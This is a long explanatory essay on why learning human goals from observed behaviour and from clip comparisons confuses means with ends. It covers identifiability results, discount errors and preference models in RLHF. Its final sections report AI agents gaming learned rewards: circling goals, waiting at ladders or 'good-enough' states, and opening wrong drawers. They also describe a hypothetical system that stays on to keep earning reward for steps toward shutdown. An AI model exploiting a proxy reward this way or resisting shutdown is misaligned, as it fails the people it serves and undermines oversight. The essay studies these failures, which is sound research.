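Steinhardt and Evans's concern about short snapshots of many people draws on econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. Econometricians distinguish panel data, which follow the same people over time, from repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time. Most opinion polls are cross-sections. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, 2% of voters could have switched to her, or 6% could have switched to her while 4% switched away, since both produce the same totals.

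Short clips from many kitchens also fail to separate means from ends. Suppose half the clips show someone chopping and half show someone cooking. Everyone may be making soup, filmed at different stages. Or half the people may be practising their knife skills while the other half cook onions they bought ready chopped. The collection would look the same either way, and a million more clips would only make the estimated proportions more precise. The original EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D recordings are closer to panel data, which follow the same people over time, but cutting the footage into clips and shuffling them turns it into a cross-section.

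Long records of one person can also have systematic gaps. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student whose online activity shows her reading course notes most days. The exam, the pass mark and the internship she gets as a result are much less likely to appear in the record. Similarly, a head camera worn only in the kitchen would record years of cooking but few of the meals.

Even a complete record can favor the wrong theory. In the example of the 99 boring days, the mistaken theory that the person enjoys boredom is right 99% of the time. A program that identifies the goal can do better only if it also accurately models how the boring tasks lead there. If it makes two mistakes in the 100 days, perhaps because it expects her to take a day off, it scores 98%, which is lower than the wrong theory's score. In a longer plan, the true goal makes a visible difference on a smaller share of days, so small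 errors elsewhere can more easily outweigh it.

Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Someone studying for an exam, unlike someone reading textbooks for fun, skips the chapters that the exam won't cover and rereads the ones she found hard. A program that understood her goal could predict these details, which might give it a clear advantage over 99 days. They consider the objection reasonable but reply that similar hopes have failed before. Linguists have good reasons to think that sentences have a branching structure, yet for a long time the programs that best predicted the next word ignored it and relied mainly on the previous few words. The structure mattered only in uncommon cases, so getting it right hardly improved overall accuracy.

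The history of language models since then weakens this reply. Modern models have no built-in grammar trees either, but with enough text and computing power they learned to track relationships across long passages, because this did improve their predictions. A large enough video model might likewise learn to detect how an exam candidate studies, or that a cook making soup chops more roughly than a student whose work will be marked. That would help when the purpose visibly affects the action, but not when a soup-maker and an enthusiast hold the knife in the same way.

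Steinhardt and Evans also suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that depend most on the person's goal, as a partial remedy. In the onion example, these are predictions about the step after the chopping, where the soup-maker and the student first behave differently. A clip that ends with the chopping doesn't show that step, so the remedy doesn't apply.

### Changing the circumstances

Seeing the same person act in different circumstances helps. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates this with a maze. An agent always takes a shortest path to a square *x*, and sometimes passes through another square *y*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps *y* is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent visits it when that doesn't make the journey longer. The agent's behavior in the original maze can't settle which is true. An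 experimenter can move the walls to find out whether the agent still wants to visit *y*, and how much. In one rearranged maze, the agent heads for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

Amin and Singh separate this kind of uncertainty, which experiments can remove, from a harmless kind that they can't. Doubling all of a person's rewards, or adding the same amount to the reward for every state, doesn't change what she does in any environment. Experiments also can't rule out that she is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent person might do anything, including what the experimenter saw.

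They then worked out how few experiments someone with complete control of the environment would need. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the best is left. The same procedure finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each round halves the uncertainty, so a world with 1,000 states would need about 27 experiments to place every reward within 1% of the full range. In a fixed environment, no amount of watching is enough. In their simulations of 100-square mazes with rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 on its worst square.

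An experimenter can't rearrange a real kitchen so freely, because that would require, for example, turning soup back into a whole onion. Amin and Singh therefore also studied an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed set of environments. The simple strategy of choosing the environment expected to rule out the most reward functions does nearly as well as the best possible strategy.

Cao and colleagues prove that a program can usually recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, from her behaviour in only two environments, provided that the rewards are the same in both and either the discount rates or the transition probabilities differ. Two are enough because the proof assumes that she chooses somewhat randomly, to a known degree. How often she takes the second-best action then shows how much worse she thinks it is, whereas always taking the best action would reveal only the order.

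The two environments must differ in such a way that no change to the values of the states, other than adding a constant, could explain the behaviour in both. The three cooks show what can go wrong when an environment changes too little or in the wrong place. In the last row of the table, a neighbour offers a free pot of soup that the cook must take now or not at all, and taking it means putting the onion away.

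| Circumstances | Soup-maker | Student | Tidy cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole onion, stove works | chop 7.1, wait 6.39 | chop 7.1, wait 6.39 | chop 7.1, wait 6.39 |
| Chopped onion, stove works | cook 9, wait 8.1 | cook −1, wait 0 | cook 0, wait −0.9 |
| Whole onion, stove broken | chop −1, wait 0 | chop 7.1, wait 6.39 | chop −1, wait 0 |
| Whole onion, free soup on offer | accept 10, chop 7.1 | accept 0, chop 7.1 | accept 1, chop 7.1 |

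The broken stove distinguishes only the student from the soup-maker. If the tidy cook chops the onion, she will have to look at it indefinitely, and a loss of 0.9 at every step adds up to 9. That cancels her pleasure in the chopping and leaves her with −1, the same as the soup-maker. The free soup distinguishes both the student and the tidy cook from the soup-maker. It offers the end without the means, so the soup-maker takes it while the other two go on chopping.

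Cao and colleagues also warn that two environments may satisfy the condition in theory but be so alike that small errors in measuring the person's behaviour produce large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, observing the person in a second kitchen with a slightly slower stove would be of little use.

Households in a large video collection vary naturally, and some lack an onion, a working stove or a family to feed. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to several people, and shows that a weaker condition is enough if the aim is only to act well in new environments, not to identify every reward. But the proofs assume that all of these people want the same things, which is plausible for several drivers on the same delivery job and much less so for strangers in their own homes. If a woman with a broken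 stove chops an onion, a program that pools everyone's clips might infer that people with working stoves also chop for its own sake, when she may be the only one practising. To use variation between households, a program must already be able to tell which differences in behaviour come from people's circumstances and which come from their wants, and this is the problem the variation was supposed to help solve.

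### Errors in the discount rate

These results also assume that the program knows how heavily the person discounts the future. Estimates of human discount rates vary widely, and programmers often choose a figure for convenience. Skalse and Abate proved in a 2023 paper that a program generally needs exactly the right discount rate to guarantee that its inferred reward has the same best actions as the true reward. They supposed at the time that a small error in the rate would cause only a small error in the reward.

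*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5. The paper proves that if a standard program for inferring rewards from behavior assumes a discount rate that is even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the true one.

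A kitchen version of their example shows how this happens. Suppose the cook can either give up, which is worth 0, or chop the onion and then cook it. Her real discount factor is 0.89, so the plan is worth −1 + 0.89 × 9 = 7.01. Suppose also that her reward for chopping rises by 890 and her reward for cooking falls by 1,000. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 0.89 × 1,000 = 890 and cancels the gain, and she behaves as before. But a program that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 counts the loss as 900. It now values the plan at 7.1 − 10 = −2.9 and recommends giving up. The same behaviour fits both sets of rewards, but the program recommends cooking under the first set and giving up under the second. If the error in the discount factor were smaller, larger changes to the rewards would have the same effect.

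Moving reward between a means and its end leaves behaviour unchanged at only one discount rate, so Cao and colleagues use behaviour at a second rate to detect the move. But a program that assumes the wrong rates may attribute a difference in behaviour to what the person wants when it comes from how patient she is.

Skalse and Abate found the same sensitivity to errors about how the world works. This is a serious problem for video, since footage of a kitchen doesn't show the probability that the stove will light. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a fuller treatment, reports that all three standard choice rules have both weaknesses. They also leave the reward too uncertain to guarantee good behaviour when the program moves to an environment with different dynamics or a different discount rate, even if it made no errors in the original one.

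These are worst cases, and their rewards can be unrealistic. Hardly anyone would gain 890 units of reward from chopping an onion and then lose 1,000 by cooking it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a program could avoid some of the trouble by considering only a restricted set of reward functions, provided the set is sure to include the true one. For example, if a person wants exactly one thing, an error in the discount rate no longer matters in the same way. A prior that favours a few simple wants would therefore help a great deal in practice. But it would favour the student, who wants only a chopped onion, just as much as the soup-maker, so it wouldn't help tell them apart.

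People may not have a single discount rate. Psychologists often find that hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward *t* steps away by 1/(1 + *kt*), fits human choices better than a constant discount factor. Someone who discounts this way can change their mind partway through a plan. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, imagine someone who considers joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits at the step after that have a reward of 30. With *k* = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so she joins. Once she has joined, the exercise is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

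Recording her past the cut-off would make the problem worse for a program that assumes consistent preferences. The footage would show her paying for a membership and never using it, and the program might infer that she wanted the membership for its own sake. It could make the same mistake about a tired cook who chops an onion, looks at the stove and orders a takeaway. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount in this way, even unlimited data on their behaviour generally leaves the reward too uncertain to work out what they should do under a different pattern of discounting.

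Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of a similar mistake. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. By the sixth day, a program that modeled her as rational apart from random slips assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the work. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never did, although it was given the same observations.

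Allowing for known biases doesn't solve every case. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or expects to relapse whatever he does. He would smoke in nearly every circumstance one could observe, so the theory that he values smoking would predict his behaviour very well. They think the theory could still be false, and that people reject it because of what they know about addiction, knowledge that is hard to formalize as an assumption in a program.

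## How human judgements of short clips become rewards for means

A designer who can't tell what people want by watching them act can ask them to judge actions instead. Usually, a person watches two short clips, typically of a robot or a game-playing program, and says which is better. Software then fits a reward function to the answers, and the robot or game-playing program trains on it. The answers are evidence of what the viewer wants, which may differ from what anyone in the clip wants. But a viewer may choose a clip because it shows something they want for its own sake or because it shows a means to something else they want.

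### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised this method. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair. A neural network gave a reward to every moment of a clip. The program added these rewards up and predicted the contractor's choice with the formula

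*P*(clip 1 chosen) = *e*<sup>*R*₁</sup> / (*e*<sup>*R*₁</sup> + *e*<sup>*R*₂</sup>)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two totals. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the actual choices as well as possible. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

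They kept the clips short to save the contractors' time. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. But with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on.

The formula assumes that viewers judge a clip only by what happens in it. The contractors' instructions matched this assumption: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." But in a blog post, *Learning through human feedback*, three of the same researchers (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described the viewer as picking the clip that "best shows steps towards fulfilling the desired goal". A viewer who followed this description would choose clips for what they lead to.

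Some contractors seem to have rewarded means to an end. In the racing game Enduro, players score by passing other cars, but Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to reward any progress towards passing one. This helped because a program exploring at random rarely passes a car and so has little to learn from the score.

Their robot experiments are weaker evidence that people look ahead. After 1,400 comparisons, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, cite this result as a sign that people's choices depend on future rewards. However, the 1,400 comparisons came from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward, while the human contractors supplied 700 per task. A learned reward can therefore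 give credit to means even if no one looks ahead. This may be because a choice between two clips doesn't show which moments earned the reward, so the moments just before it may get some of the credit.

### Three ways to score a clip

Marklund and Van Roy compare three rules that viewers might be following. For a clip of *n* steps, with sums running over those steps, the rules are:

| Score | Formula | What the viewer judges |
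|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | The reward inside the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [*Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *V*\*(*s*ₜ)] | How close each action is to the best one available |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *V*(*s*ₙ) | The reward inside the clip plus what she expects afterwards |

Here *Q*\* is the total reward expected from taking an action and then acting as well as possible, and *V*\* is the total expected from acting as well as possible from the start. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. The *V* in the last row is the viewer's estimate of the future, which may be wrong.

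In the earlier onion example, where chopping and cooking each cost 1, soup pays 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, a viewer who wants only soup would score three one-step clips as follows:

| | Chopping a whole onion | Leaving the onion whole | Cooking a chopped onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 7.1 | 6.39 | 9 |

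Partial return ranks doing nothing above chopping, because the clip of chopping contains the effort but not the soup. The other two rules both score chopping 0.71 higher than doing nothing. Cumulative advantage scores cooking the same as chopping, since each is the right thing to do at the time, while bootstrapped return scores cooking higher because it produces the soup straight away.

Two of the rules also depend on what the viewer believes. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps along the ordinary route to the treasure. Partial return favours A, because its total is −1 and B's is −2. Two viewers who both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly may choose differently if they disagree about what happens at the left edge. A viewer who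 thinks the edge is a dead end will prefer B, because it brings the robot closer to the treasure. A viewer who thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer A, because it puts the robot on a short cut.

Suppose the second viewer is wrong about the walls. A program that has the true map and assumes she chooses by cumulative advantage will treat her choice of A as well informed, so it has to infer that she finds something on the left rewarding. If the program assumes the bootstrapped-return rule instead, it can infer that she expects good things to follow from being on the left, and leave its estimate of her reward function unchanged.

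### Tests on human viewers

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the cumulative-advantage rule with the sign reversed, which they call regret. In their example, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, while another shows the car escaping with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, but they suspect that most people would prefer the second.

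The researchers tested the rules on people recruited online, who learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Most moves cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. The participants then compared pairs of short paths. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the path that did more to improve the van's prospects.

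Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person made. This is good evidence that people look beyond the clip, but neither rule predicts individual choices very well.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people follow whichever rule the program assumes. One experiment, with nine people in each group, changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making shifted choices towards regret, but not by a statistically significant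 amount. If the effect of the first question is typical, the 2017 instruction to judge only witnessed events probably reduced looking ahead without eliminating it.

Training had a larger effect. People who learned to calculate partial return or regret followed the rule closely in the game they had practised. In a second game with different rewards, only training in partial return still had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. The untrained group's choices were also already close to regret, and fitted it better than the choices of the group trained in partial return fitted partial return.

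Making people follow the assumed rule didn't always produce a better reward function. In the game used for practice, the program learned a worse reward function from the answers of people trained in partial return than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in partial-return answers.

Their experiments can't show whether people use regret or bootstrapped return. Both paths in a pair started on the same square, and in most of the experiments each move had only one possible outcome. Under these conditions, the two rules predict the same choices as long as the viewer's expectations are correct. Bootstrapped return was designed for cases where the viewer's beliefs are badly wrong, which was unlikely here because the participants had learned the true map and rewards. The researchers leave bootstrapped return to future work.

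*SP3O* (2026) reports that partial return is still the usual assumption, and proposes a compromise between it and regret. Viewers would need to understand how the behaviour they are judging is likely to turn out, but not how the best possible behaviour would. This is less demanding than regret, since someone can often tell that a cook is on course to make soup without knowing the best way to make it.

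### When the learned reward is the value function

Suppose viewers choose by bootstrapped return, but the program assumes partial return. Marklund and colleagues prove what the program learns in a simple case. Each pair consists of two one-step clips that start in the same state *s*₀ and end in different states, *s*₁ and *s*₁′. Rewards belong to states, and the program counts the reward of the last state as well as the first. The viewer's choice depends on the difference between her scores:

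[*r*(*s*₀) + *V*(*s*₁)] − [*r*(*s*₀) + *V*(*s*₁′)] = *V*(*s*₁) − *V*(*s*₁′)

The program models the same choice using the difference between its learned rewards, *r̂*(*s*₁) − *r̂*(*s*₁′), since the starting state cancels out there too. With unlimited comparisons, it can match the viewer's choice probabilities exactly, which requires the two differences to be equal. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states, the differences add up along each chain, so the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

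For example, a viewer might value a chopped onion at 9 and a whole one at 7.1. The program would give the chopped onion a reward 1.9 higher than the whole one, even if the viewer wanted chopped onion only for soup. The proof doesn't require the viewer's values to be correct, so her mistakes also become part of the reward. If she wrongly thinks a robot can pass through a wall to reach a goal, the program will reward the robot for standing beside the wall.

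One-step clips are an extreme case. Christiano and colleagues used robot clips of 15 to 60 steps, and the two clips in a pair generally started in different states. In a longer clip, the viewer counts the reward at every step but the value of only the last state, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value. This mixture is not necessarily much safer, since Marklund and colleagues show in a three-state example that even a small share of value in the reward can make an agent behave very badly.

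The mixture also depends on which pairs people see. Marklund and Van Roy describe two actions with rewards of 0 and 0.5. The first leads to a state that the viewer values at 1, and the second to a state she values at −1. Adding reward and state value gives the first clip a score of 1 and the second −0.5, so she usually chooses the less rewarding action. If this pair comes up often enough, the program will learn a higher reward for the first action than for the second. A designer who chooses pairs for another reason, such as how much the program would learn from them, may therefore change the goal it learns.

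### When the learned reward is the advantage

If viewers choose by regret, what the same program learns is less harmful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that it learns an approximation of the advantage. In the onion kitchen, the exact advantage is 0 for chopping a whole onion and −0.71 for leaving it, then 0 for cooking the chopped onion and −0.9 for leaving it. An agent rewarded with these numbers can get at most 0 in total, and only by taking the best action at every step, so it makes the soup. It also tends to learn quickly, because each reward already reflects the consequences of the action. Knox and colleagues think this may be why programs that assume partial return often work well, although the assumption describes people poorly.

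The approximation is less reliable. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so these comparisons can't determine that amount. Suppose the program learns rewards that are all 1 too high. An agent that chops and then cooks now gets 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the task ends. If it leaves the onion whole, it gets 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 at every step, which adds up to 2.9 if it never stops. The agent would do nothing forever, although both sets of rewards fit the viewers' choices equally well.

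Knox and colleagues found this kind of error in simulations on 90 small grids. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. One agent did better than the other in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict which one from the highest total reward an agent could get by going round a loop. If that total was positive, an agent that added up rewards would never finish the task. If it was negative, the agent would always finish, even when carrying on was better.

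A partial solution is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This gives the program a fixed point to measure from. In the simulations, adding these clips brought the best available reward in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

One mistaken assumption can produce either the value function or the advantage, depending on what the program attaches rewards to. Bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage predict the same choices if the two clips start in the same state, each action has only one possible outcome, and the viewer's expectations are correct. A program that attaches rewards to actions can fit those choices with the advantage, but one that attaches rewards only to states, as in the theorem, has to fit them with the values of the states. A network that scores single video frames is more like the second program, because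 it gives a picture of chopped onion the same score whether someone has just finished chopping it or left it there an hour ago.

### Fitting reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the program learn a reward function and a value function together, and predict choices from the bootstrapped return, which is the reward accumulated during a clip plus the value of its final state. The program can tell the two functions apart because a chopped onion in the middle of a clip adds only its reward, while one at the end adds everything the viewer expects to follow. Behaviour up to a single cut-off is consistent with the chopped onion being either a means or an end, but comparing clips with different cut-offs can distinguish the two.

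Their proof rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the viewer's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. Her beliefs don't have to be true, but she must imagine all these futures with the same beliefs about how the world works and how the agent will act. She must also think that the starting point has no effect on the share of its time the agent spends in each state in the very long run.

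Given these axioms, some pair of reward and value functions describes her preferences between clips, and the reward function in any such pair correctly ranks complete futures. For example, a chess player may often choose clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but the program can attribute these choices to the value of the resulting position and still learn that she only wants to win.

This method can even distinguish the soup-maker from the tidy cook, who gets most of her satisfaction from chopping but, in a kitchen with a working stove, acts exactly like the soup-maker. Suppose each woman compares a clip of someone chopping a whole onion with a clip of someone cooking a chopped one. If they judge by bootstrapped return, the soup-maker scores the clips 7.1 and 9 and usually chooses the cooking, while the tidy cook scores them 7.1 and 0 and nearly always chooses the chopping. If they judge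 by cumulative advantage, both clips score 0 for both women, so their answers would be uninformative.

The result therefore depends on viewers giving a clip credit for starting closer to the goal, which they may not do. The 2017 instructions for Atari games told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including whether it had more lives or had reached a later level. The main analysis in the 2022 experiment measured how choices varied with the change in value from the start of a path to its end, so it doesn't show whether people give credit for a closer start.

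Marklund and Van Roy also consider people who follow other rules. If people choose by partial return, the method still works, because the program can set the value of every state to zero. If they choose by cumulative advantage and understand the environment correctly, the method learns a reward that is reliable in that environment but could be misleading in another, such as a kitchen with a broken stove. If they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three learning methods is guaranteed to recover what they want.

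### The 5-by-5 grid

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One believed the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she put a high value on every corner. Each compared three-step clips of random movement and chose between them by bootstrapped return, with some randomness. The researchers removed pairs in which both clips ended on the same square, to make the problem harder.

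The program recovered the same reward function from both people, although they made different choices. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1. That is 600 comparisons for each of the grid's 25 squares, which is a lot. A network that recognises similar states might need far fewer, but the experiment didn't test this because it used a separate number for each square.

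Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. Large differences in value hide small differences in reward, which makes it harder to learn about means such as the chopped onion.

The program learned faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, especially when the values were large. The viewer expects the same future after either clip, so the values cancel out and her choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. For example, two clips might end with the same chopped onion, one chopped by hand and the other in a food processor. A preference between them would show how she feels about the two methods, and even a program that assumed partial return would interpret it correctly.

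A program can learn nothing about the soup from such a pair. To learn the reward for soup, it needs clips that include soup. For example, a woman could eat soup and wash up in one clip and only wash up in another, with both ending in the same clean kitchen. If the clips instead ended just after the chopping, the program could learn that a chopped onion has a high value and little reward. That would show that the viewer wanted the onion for something else, but not what.

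The evidence for the method so far comes from simulated choices on this grid, not from real video. The method assumes that the viewer's reward depends on a state the program can observe, which Marklund and Van Roy call a strong assumption. On the grid, the state is the robot's position. In a kitchen clip, the stove may be out of shot, and two viewers may guess differently about whether it is on. The method also assumes that the viewer's beliefs stay fixed as she watches, but someone who sees a cook burn an onion in one clip may expect less of the same cook in the next.

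## What an agent does when a means is rewarded as an end

A learned reward that contains some value also rewards an agent for reaching states that people want only for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which an agent with a slightly wrong reward does worse than one that does nothing. Their example refutes the hypothesis that rewarding these states is harmless or even useful. That hypothesis rests on the idea that people pass through these states on the way to their goals, so rewarding them might lead the agent along the same route.

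### The three-state example

The agent is always in a common state, an instrumental state or a terminal state, and at each step it can stay or move. The common state has a reward of 0. Trying to move from there succeeds only with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the instrumental state, which has a reward of −1. Moving from the instrumental state takes the agent to the terminal state, which has a large reward *M*, and one step later the agent is back in the common state. The person wants the highest long-run average reward per step.

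When *M* is 20 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. A round trip averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.186 per step. The paper's general formula, ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε), gives the same figure.

Now suppose a designer uses a proxy reward that is correct except that it pays 1 in the instrumental state:

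| Behaviour | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

The agent stays in the instrumental state, where its true average of −1 is the worst that any behaviour can achieve.

A much smaller reward would have the same effect. If the proxy gives a reward of *x* in the instrumental state, the agent averages *x* per step by staying there and (*x* + 20)/102 per step by making round trips. Staying is better whenever *x* is above 20/101, which is about 0.198, or 1% of the prize.

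The threshold depends heavily on how long the agent has to wait in the common state. In their own diagram, Marklund and colleagues use ε = 1/15, which shortens the round trip to 17 steps and raises the threshold to 1.25. A payment of 1 would then do no harm, because the agent would earn about 1.24 per step by making the round trip. The same reward error can therefore be disastrous in one environment and harmless in another.

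A learned reward may be wrong in every state, so Marklund and colleagues also define a degree of conflation, β. The proxy is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value function, up to scale and an added constant. With *M* = 20 and ε = 0.01, the instrumental state's value is 18.6 higher than the common state's, although its reward is lower. If β is 0.1, the instrumental state's reward relative to the common state rises from −1 to about 0.96 under the proxy, while the prize stays at almost exactly 20. The agent stops making the trip once β exceeds about 0.061.

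Under the main theorem, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst outcome if the prize is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. For β = 0.1, the proof guarantees this when *M* is above 900 and ε is below about 0.033, but the example shows that a prize of 20 can be enough. Another theorem covers a reward that consists entirely of value, and a program can learn such a reward from people's comparisons of one-step clips. With ε = 0.01, the agent then stops short of any prize above about 1.01. The trip is worth making only if the prize is more than 1, so this covers almost every case in which the person would want the agent to go.

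### When an environment is sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this mistake. It has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose reward is well below average. They prove their result only for the three-state example and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value.

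Dinner happens once a day, but a kitchen robot can chop onions all day. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 20 for making soup for dinner and 1 for each onion it chops. Chopping an onion takes 20 seconds, and turning it into soup takes another 580. The robot could chop 29 more onions in that time, for a reward of 29, so it never makes the soup. If the reward per onion were 0.5, those 29 onions would add only 14.5 and the robot would make dinner, but it would then go back to chopping until the onions ran out.

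If the reward scored single frames, the robot wouldn't even need to chop more onions. In the earlier onion example, the chopped onion had a value of 9, and the value was 0 once the cook had her soup. A reward equal to those values would give the robot 9 for every step it stood next to a chopped onion, and 0 after it made the soup.

Many robot tasks lack the first property. A robot that has opened a drawer can leave it open for the rest of the session and keep collecting the reward for an open drawer. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that relies on this. A vision-language model divides videos of a task into stages, such as approaching, grasping and inserting. At each step, the robot gets a score that rises towards 1 as it advances through the stages, and exactly 1 if it has succeeded. If the robot can remain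 in the finished state, finishing is at least as good as waiting just short of it. If the session ended at the moment of success, staying at 0.95 for 50 steps would earn far more than finishing.

Some goals can be achieved only once. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment may begin by asking a patient to go a minute without washing their hands, then longer. If the system is rewarded for each of these short successes, and cured patients leave, it gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. In their most extreme example, a person wants an AI system to shut down. If the system is rewarded for steps towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

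### Agents that stopped at a means

The earliest case that Marklund and colleagues collect dates from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely. Circling can only have increased its total reward because it lost less reward by riding away than it gained by riding back. In 2016, Amodei and Clark described a boat-racing game in which an agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never completed a lap.

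People wrote both of those rewards by hand. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues instead trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people's preferences and demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. The agent received the learned reward for being at the top of the ladder, and it stayed there. This case closely matches the three-state example, since the agent could stand on the top rung indefinitely but finish the level only once. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a different error, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

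Robots trained with learned progress rewards have shown similar behaviour. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people to estimate how much of a task is complete. Robots that learned from these estimates succeeded 85.0% of the time on three real tasks. When the researchers removed a correction to the way the estimates became rewards, the robots learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there, and success fell to 41.3%.

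In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots started with random movements and tried to learn 40 tasks using only a model's estimates of their progress. With estimates from GPT-5, a general-purpose model released in 2025, the robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven tasks. In many of the failures, estimated progress was high but the robot had little real success. GPT-5 repeatedly gave moderate scores when the gripper was close to an object or lined up with it but hadn't finished the task. With estimates from a model trained specially for the purpose, the robots reached the same rate on 24 tasks. Training that model only on expert videos made it much easier to exploit, because it then gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal. Clips of competent cooks are also expert videos, and rarely show someone failing just before the end.

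*Video-MTR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about long videos that was rewarded for retrieving relevant frames as well as for answering correctly. The paper also reports on a comparison version that got the retrieval reward even when its final answer was wrong. That version kept retrieving frames to collect more reward, and its answers didn't improve.

Rising success rates don't rule out such problems. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from the reward model described in *Robometer* (2026). Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. On a physical robot, the same training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the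 outcomes it can replace. Most failed attempts achieved very little, so opening the wrong drawer scored well by comparison. The robot was confusing two objects, not a means and an end, but the same explanation applies more widely. A robot that leaves a neat pile of chopped onion might outscore one that drops the knife, and training could then produce more finished dinners but also more attempts that stop after the chopping.

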